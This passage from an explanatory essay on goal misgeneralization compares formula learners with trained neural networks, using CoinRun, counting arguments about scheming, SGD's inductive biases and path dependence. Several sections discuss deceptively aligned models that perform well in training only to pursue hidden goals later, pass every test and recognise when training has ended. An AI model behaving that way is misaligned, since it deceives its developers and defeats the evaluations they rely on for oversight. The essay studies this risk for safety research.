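The team proposed distinguishing goal misgeneralization from specification gaming by asking how the raters would have scored a polite refusal. Suppose half the raters would give the robbery advice 9 out of 10 and the other half would give it 1, for an average of 5. If a refusal would have averaged 7, the model misgeneralized, because the raters' standards favored refusing. If a refusal would have averaged 3, the same advice is specification gaming, because the raters' standards favored giving it.

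In formula inference, a rating that was never given would correspond to a missing label on a trace the teacher had not been shown, and the learner could ask for it. For InstructGPT, someone would have to reconstruct how the raters would have applied their instructions at the time. The DeepMind team expects such cases to become harder to classify as systems grow more complex, because it will be harder to collect and analyze the ratings people gave and to work out the ratings they would have given.

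## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

When a label is missing, both a formula learner and a language model are left with several hypotheses that fit the evidence, and something else determines which one they adopt. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical study of networks that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, argues that every learning algorithm needs some preference to choose among such hypotheses. In deep learning this preference is implicit, because nobody designed the algorithm to have it.

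In the small model, a person can count the tied hypotheses. Some AI safety researchers have used a looser version of this count to argue that trained systems will probably end up with unwanted goals.

### Counting the goals that fit

Their argument concerns an extreme kind of proxy. A scheming or deceptively aligned model has its own goal and does well in training only because this will help it pursue that goal later. Evan Hubinger, in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares the designer to the Christian God looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God, Martin Luther because he is determined to do whatever it says, and a schemer because he has an ulterior motive. All three behave alike, so Hubinger asks how many models there are of each kind. There is only one way to share God's values exactly, but almost any ulterior motive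 would produce the same behavior.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives a version with gold coins. If training rewards a model for getting coins, a model that isn't scheming has to value coins, reward, or something that closely tracks them. A schemer can value paperclips, staples or happiness, since any of these could give it a reason to perform well for now. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so training will probably produce a schemer.

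Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because the last step assumes that training is equally likely to select any of the models. Similarly, Bob's area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well eat at a Mexican restaurant anyway. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. Many different goals could lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously unless there is a good reason why training would avoid it.

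*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects both versions. It points out that the same reasoning implies that neural networks never generalize. In one example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the 992 problems has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly all the remaining problems wrong, yet trained networks generalize. Belrose and Pope conclude that not knowing which hypothesis training favors is no reason to treat all hypotheses as equally likely. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, whereas Hubinger considers it the default outcome of machine learning.

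Hubinger and others replied that one should count settings of a network's weights rather than functions. Many settings compute the same function, and simple functions have more of them. For example, if one program needs 300 bits of a 1,000-bit memory and another needs 400, the first leaves 100 more bits free, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many ways to fill the rest of the memory. Counting settings therefore predicts that a network will learn addition rather than a list of arbitrary answers. A commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope argued that counting settings also favors schemers, because a design that leaves the goal blank, to be filled by whatever bits are there, is shorter than one that specifies a particular goal. Another asked what counting adds once possibilities are weighted by simplicity. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is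 wrong, but a guess close to 0.6 is safe.

The coin-and-exit example shows how much a count depends on the description. Suppose an agent in the new level goes to the exit, ignores the coin and stays out of lava. The table gives the share of fitting formulas that this behavior satisfies.

| What is counted | Total | Satisfied by going only to the exit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written conjunctions | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
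| Meanings | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Meanings that still differ in the new level | 17 | 6 | 35% |

The first share is lowest because strict goals can be written in more ways by adding redundant clauses, even when those goals are impossible in the new level. In a computer's memory, redundancy favors the shortest programs. So even if people agree to count written forms rather than meanings, they need to know which language the forms are written in.

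*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes a more general version of this point with Bertrand's paradox. Someone can draw a random chord of a circle by picking two points on the circumference, a point along a radius, or a midpoint anywhere inside the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on the method. One commenter replied that goals friendly to humans take up a tiny part of the space under almost any description, unless someone builds them in. The post's author answered that a trait can be rare in the whole space and still be a common result of selection. For example, very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs readily.

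Carlsmith makes a similar point with invented numbers. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and each training step can halve the possibilities. Then 100 extra steps would overcome the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. Labels also narrow the possibilities quickly in the small model, where four of them reduced 12 goal meanings to one. But a training step can act against a goal only if that goal makes some difference in training. As long as the coin is on the exit square, reward cannot separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the exit, however many steps there are.

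Every number in the table would be the same for an agent that went only to the coin, for the same reason that F c and F e tied for shortest. Yet agents in CoinRun usually ran to the end of the level. The count of formulas shows only that the demonstration left the goal open. It can't detect what broke the tie, which was something in the network or its training.

### Do trained networks resemble random draws?

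Counting weight settings is useful only if training picks among them more or less at random. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. "Guess and check", by comparison, draws random weights until a set fits the data. If both methods tend to produce the same functions, a function's share of the weight settings that fit the data predicts how often training will find it.

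*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard and colleagues, 2020) estimated both probabilities for a range of networks and datasets. The random draws predicted SGD's results to a first approximation, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found a larger difference. With at most 32 training examples from two categories, networks found by guess and check did worse on new data than networks trained by SGD. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not guess and check.

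Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains the disagreement. They studied networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights and so 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings, too many to list. They instead estimated the proportion of settings that give each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that avoids combinations it has already visited often. The walk has to avoid common combinations more strongly to visit all combinations equally often, so the strength of the avoidance shows how common each one is. The table gives the smallest network's accuracy on new images of handwritten digits.

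| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Network trained by SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |

As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, SGD's advantage shrank for all three network designs on both image collections, though in several cases it grew slightly between 300 and 600. The training method matters a great deal when data is scarce, but with more data, most of the settings that fit the training images behave similarly on new ones.

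However, they can't all do so. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on new data. These networks were often close in weight space to one that SGD found. They scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%, while the SGD network scored 98.5%.

The width and depth of the network also matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies a simplified model in which a product of matrices has to match measurements of an unknown matrix with a simple structure. It scores each solution only on measurements that the training data does not determine, which makes it the closest of these studies to the choice between coin and exit. The paper proves, under mild assumptions, that as the matrices get wider, random solutions that fit the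 data become no better than solutions drawn without looking at the data. In a narrower setting, it proves that random solutions that fit the data become perfect as depth, the number of matrices in the product, grows. But the true matrix was simple by design, so a bias toward simplicity favored the right answer. The same kind of bias leads to the wrong goal when the designer wants the coin and the exit is simpler to learn.

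The most recent result is a proof for ordinary networks with continuous weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network of width W and depth D whose weights someone draws at random from all those that fit n examples. If a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, then with high probability the large network's error rate on new examples is at most about

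wdWD / n,

leaving aside constants and logarithms. For a network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and an explanation 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, the product wdWD is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. The proof builds the small network inside the large one in such a way that many other weights can vary without much effect on the output. A simple explanation therefore accounts for a huge share of the settings that fit. The result survives some wrong labels in the training data.

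This strongly supports Hubinger's reply to the addition example, but the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. In levels where the coin is always on the exit square, both goals lead to the same behavior, so an agent with either goal would count as generalizing perfectly. Pakman and colleagues note that how well a network generalizes depends on the data that come later as well as on the training data. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists predicting behavior outside the training distribution as an open problem. At present, researchers find out which way a network extrapolates only after training it.

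In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate how likely random starting weights are to behave almost exactly like a given trained network, including a small language model with 31 million parameters. In principle, someone could eventually make the same estimate for an agent that goes to the coin and one that goes to the exit, and compare the two.

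### Learning from failure

Successful demonstrations never rule out the formula "true", but reward can, because it also scores failures. In the mazes that Brown and Young used, an agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. An agent that arrived on its 20th step finished with −0.9, and one that wandered for all 200 steps finished with −20. Belrose and Pope describe a basic reinforcement learning algorithm as a kind of imitation that also works in reverse, since it makes an agent less likely to repeat actions that earned less than expected.

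Reward therefore leaves a different kind of ambiguity. It rules out goals that are too lax, since an agent pursuing them will sometimes fail, but it can leave goals that are too strict. If a detour doesn't reduce its reward, an agent that always avoids lava earns full reward even when lava is harmless, and so does one that always visits both the coin and the exit. A penalty for each step, like the one in Brown and Young's mazes, discourages such behavior when it takes more steps.

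The small model includes a preference for strict formulas mainly to keep a learner from settling on "true". An agent trained by reward doesn't need this preference because its failures already rule out "true", so using the rule as a guide to neural agents would mean worrying about the wrong error. But failures in the original level add almost nothing to the choice between coin and exit, since they rule out no other goal. A formula learner that receives labeled successes and failures is therefore closer to a neural agent than one that sees only successes, but it still faces the same tie between coin and exit.

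### Whose goal it is

A formula learner produces guesses about what somebody else wants, whereas a trained agent acquires tendencies of its own, and ordinary training doesn't lead it to treat them as guesses about its designer's wishes. When two formulas tie, the learner can report the tie and request a label, but the CoinRun agent that could ask for help mostly did so after it had passed the coin.

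A designer can still use the small model by taking the learner's place. Before training an agent, the designer could list some goals that the planned levels would not distinguish, then add a level where those goals call for different behavior. This is useful whether or not the agent ever reasons about goals, because it depends only on which behaviors the levels reward.

The comparison is much weaker for an agent that understands its own training. Hubinger agrees that a designer can fix CoinRun by moving the coin, but in the talk he assumes, for the sake of argument, that future training will be varied enough for a model to understand exactly what its designers want. A schemer would then pass every test by doing what the designers wanted, so changing the layout of the training levels wouldn't expose its goal. Searching for levels with high regret would have the same weakness. The search's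 guarantee requires the levels in deployment to belong to the space being searched, and they don't if the model can tell when training has ended.

The small model has no counterpart to this, because a temporal formula can't behave well in order to influence which formula the learner picks. The small model may therefore make it seem that enough varied levels would always resolve the ambiguity. That assumption is reasonable for the CoinRun agents, which didn't model their own training, but not for a system capable of scheming.

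### Who chooses the propositions

In the coin example, a person chose the coin, the exit and lava as the relevant features. A network learns its own features from pixels or text, and the agent that Trinh and colleagues studied may not have represented the coin at all.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that this difference is smaller than it looks. A network needs a prior preference to choose among the weight settings that fit, just as a symbolic program does to choose among formulas. People can read, dispute and replace a program's vocabulary, but the corresponding preference in a network is spread across many design choices, with no single object to inspect. If a program learns its own vocabulary, the choice passes to whoever selects the tasks it learns from.

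On this view, the small model lets us observe what is hidden in a network. This includes the case where a learner has no proposition for the coin and so cannot represent a goal that involves it.

The comparison breaks down when someone tries to predict what a particular network will learn. Hubinger describes a classifier that trains on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. When the colors are swapped, it sorts by color. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape, on average. In both experiments, people had thought of the relevant features beforehand. In the bracket experiment, however, some of the networks followed a third rule that wasn't on the researchers' list, and a network may also use features that have no name. Several hypotheses would still fit the training data equally well, but a list in human terms would leave out the one the network had learned.

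### Whether the agent has a goal at all

A temporal formula means the set of traces it accepts, including traces that never occur. Belrose and Pope hold a similar view of goals, which they call goal reductionism. They argue that attributing a goal to an AI system means describing a pattern in its behavior. They contrast this with goal realism, the view that a goal is a distinct thing inside the system, which produces the behavior and could be swapped for another goal. They doubt that training would build such a "goal slot", because machinery general enough to serve any goal takes a lot of resources, and a system that has to do only one task can specialize.

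Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit internal objective may be a poor guide to what a system does. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation. A classifier then scores each plan by how likely it is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to scheme against patients or administrators to prevent lawsuits, because such plans don't get the lowest scores.

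Belrose and Pope discuss another example that resembles the coin and the exit. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, snapping at either feeds the frog equally well, so natural selection can't favor one over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise inner goal for selection to get right, and that selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

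This reply doesn't solve the coin problem. The CoinRun agents behaved well in situations that were likely in training but ran past the coin in others. Two agents can differ in what they would do in a new level even if neither has an internal goal, just as two frogs could differ in what they would do in a laboratory full of black pellets. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind defined goal misgeneralization without requiring an internal goal, so a reductionist can accept their definition.

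Reductionism casts doubt on the assumption that one formula will describe an agent everywhere. The agent that kept collecting shields followed a mixture of two rules, and in the CoinRun agent, the critic and the part that chose actions had learned different proxies. The scattered harmful answers of the fine-tuned language models fit that assumption even less well.

Brown and Young's agents are the best evidence that a simple description can work. A single score for each object can summarize an agent's choices only if those choices meet a strict consistency condition. For example, an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should pick A over C about 88% of the time. Nothing in the agents' training required this, yet their Elo scores predicted most of their choices. However, the agents and mazes were small. Each choice was also between two objects, so the test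 couldn't reveal an ordered goal, such as "get the coin, then go to the exit", which is the kind of goal that temporal logic is meant to express.

### Training history

The order of training affected Brown and Young's agents, but it doesn't affect a rule such as "choose the shortest formula that fits". How much this difference matters depends on how sensitive training is to its history. Hubinger describes two extremes. With high path dependence, similar training runs can end in very different models, and the outcome depends on which abilities develop first and how much each step improves performance. With low path dependence, similar runs converge on much the same simple solution.

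Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of BERT that differed only by chance generalized very differently, which suggests high path dependence. The results from Mingard and colleagues suggest low path dependence, as does grokking, in which a network seems to learn little of use for a long time and then arrives at an exact method. In the talk, Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) propose something in between in *Almost Bayesian*. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, and find that it settles into the probabilities that random draws would give, adjusted for which regions of weight space it can reach.

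If path dependence is low, a written selection rule is a fair stand-in for training, even though nobody knows exactly what the rule should be. If it is high, the rule has to refer to the agent's history, which the small model can include. Suppose a learner keeps its current formula until a demonstration contradicts it. If its first level contains only an exit, it will choose F e and keep it in the level where the coin and exit share a square. If its first level contains only a coin, it will choose F c and keep that. This learner shows how the order of levels can affect which formula is chosen, but not how large the effect is in a real network.

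### Approximate fit

A version space requires an exact fit, but training can end with a network that fits slightly worse than another. Carlsmith compares this to science, where a simpler theory sometimes wins even though it fits the data less well. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) explains how the same thing can happen in Bayesian inference over a network's weights. Let U and V be two regions of weight space, one around a proxy and the other around the intended goal. In the standard approximation for large samples, the logarithm of the odds in favor of U after n examples is

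n(L_V − L_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) ln n.

L is the lowest average loss in each region, and λ is a measure of complexity. When λ is lower, more of the nearby settings do almost as well as the best one. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the proxy's loss is 0.01 higher but its λ is 10 lower. After 1,000 examples, the result is −10 + 69 = 59, which strongly favors the proxy. After 10,000, it is −100 + 92 = −8, which favors the intended goal. The paper suggests that SGD behaves similarly as training goes on, with the number of steps in place of n.

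An exact version space is a misleading model of goal misgeneralization because it drops a formula after one contrary demonstration, however simple the formula is. Formula learners that tolerate a few errors are a closer model because they weigh fit against simplicity.

A network also differs from a formula learner when the training data can't separate the two goals. L is then the same for both goals, so only the second term of the approximation affects their odds. If one goal's λ is lower by 1, the odds in its favor are about 1,000 to 1 after 1,000 examples and 10,000 to 1 after 10,000. The odds grow because each region also contains weight settings that pursue its goal imperfectly, and more data rules out more of these in the region with the higher λ. Repeating the same demonstration therefore makes a network that follows this approximation more and more likely to learn the simpler goal,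 whether or not the designer intended it, while a formula learner that treats all fitting formulas equally keeps the same odds between F c and F e.
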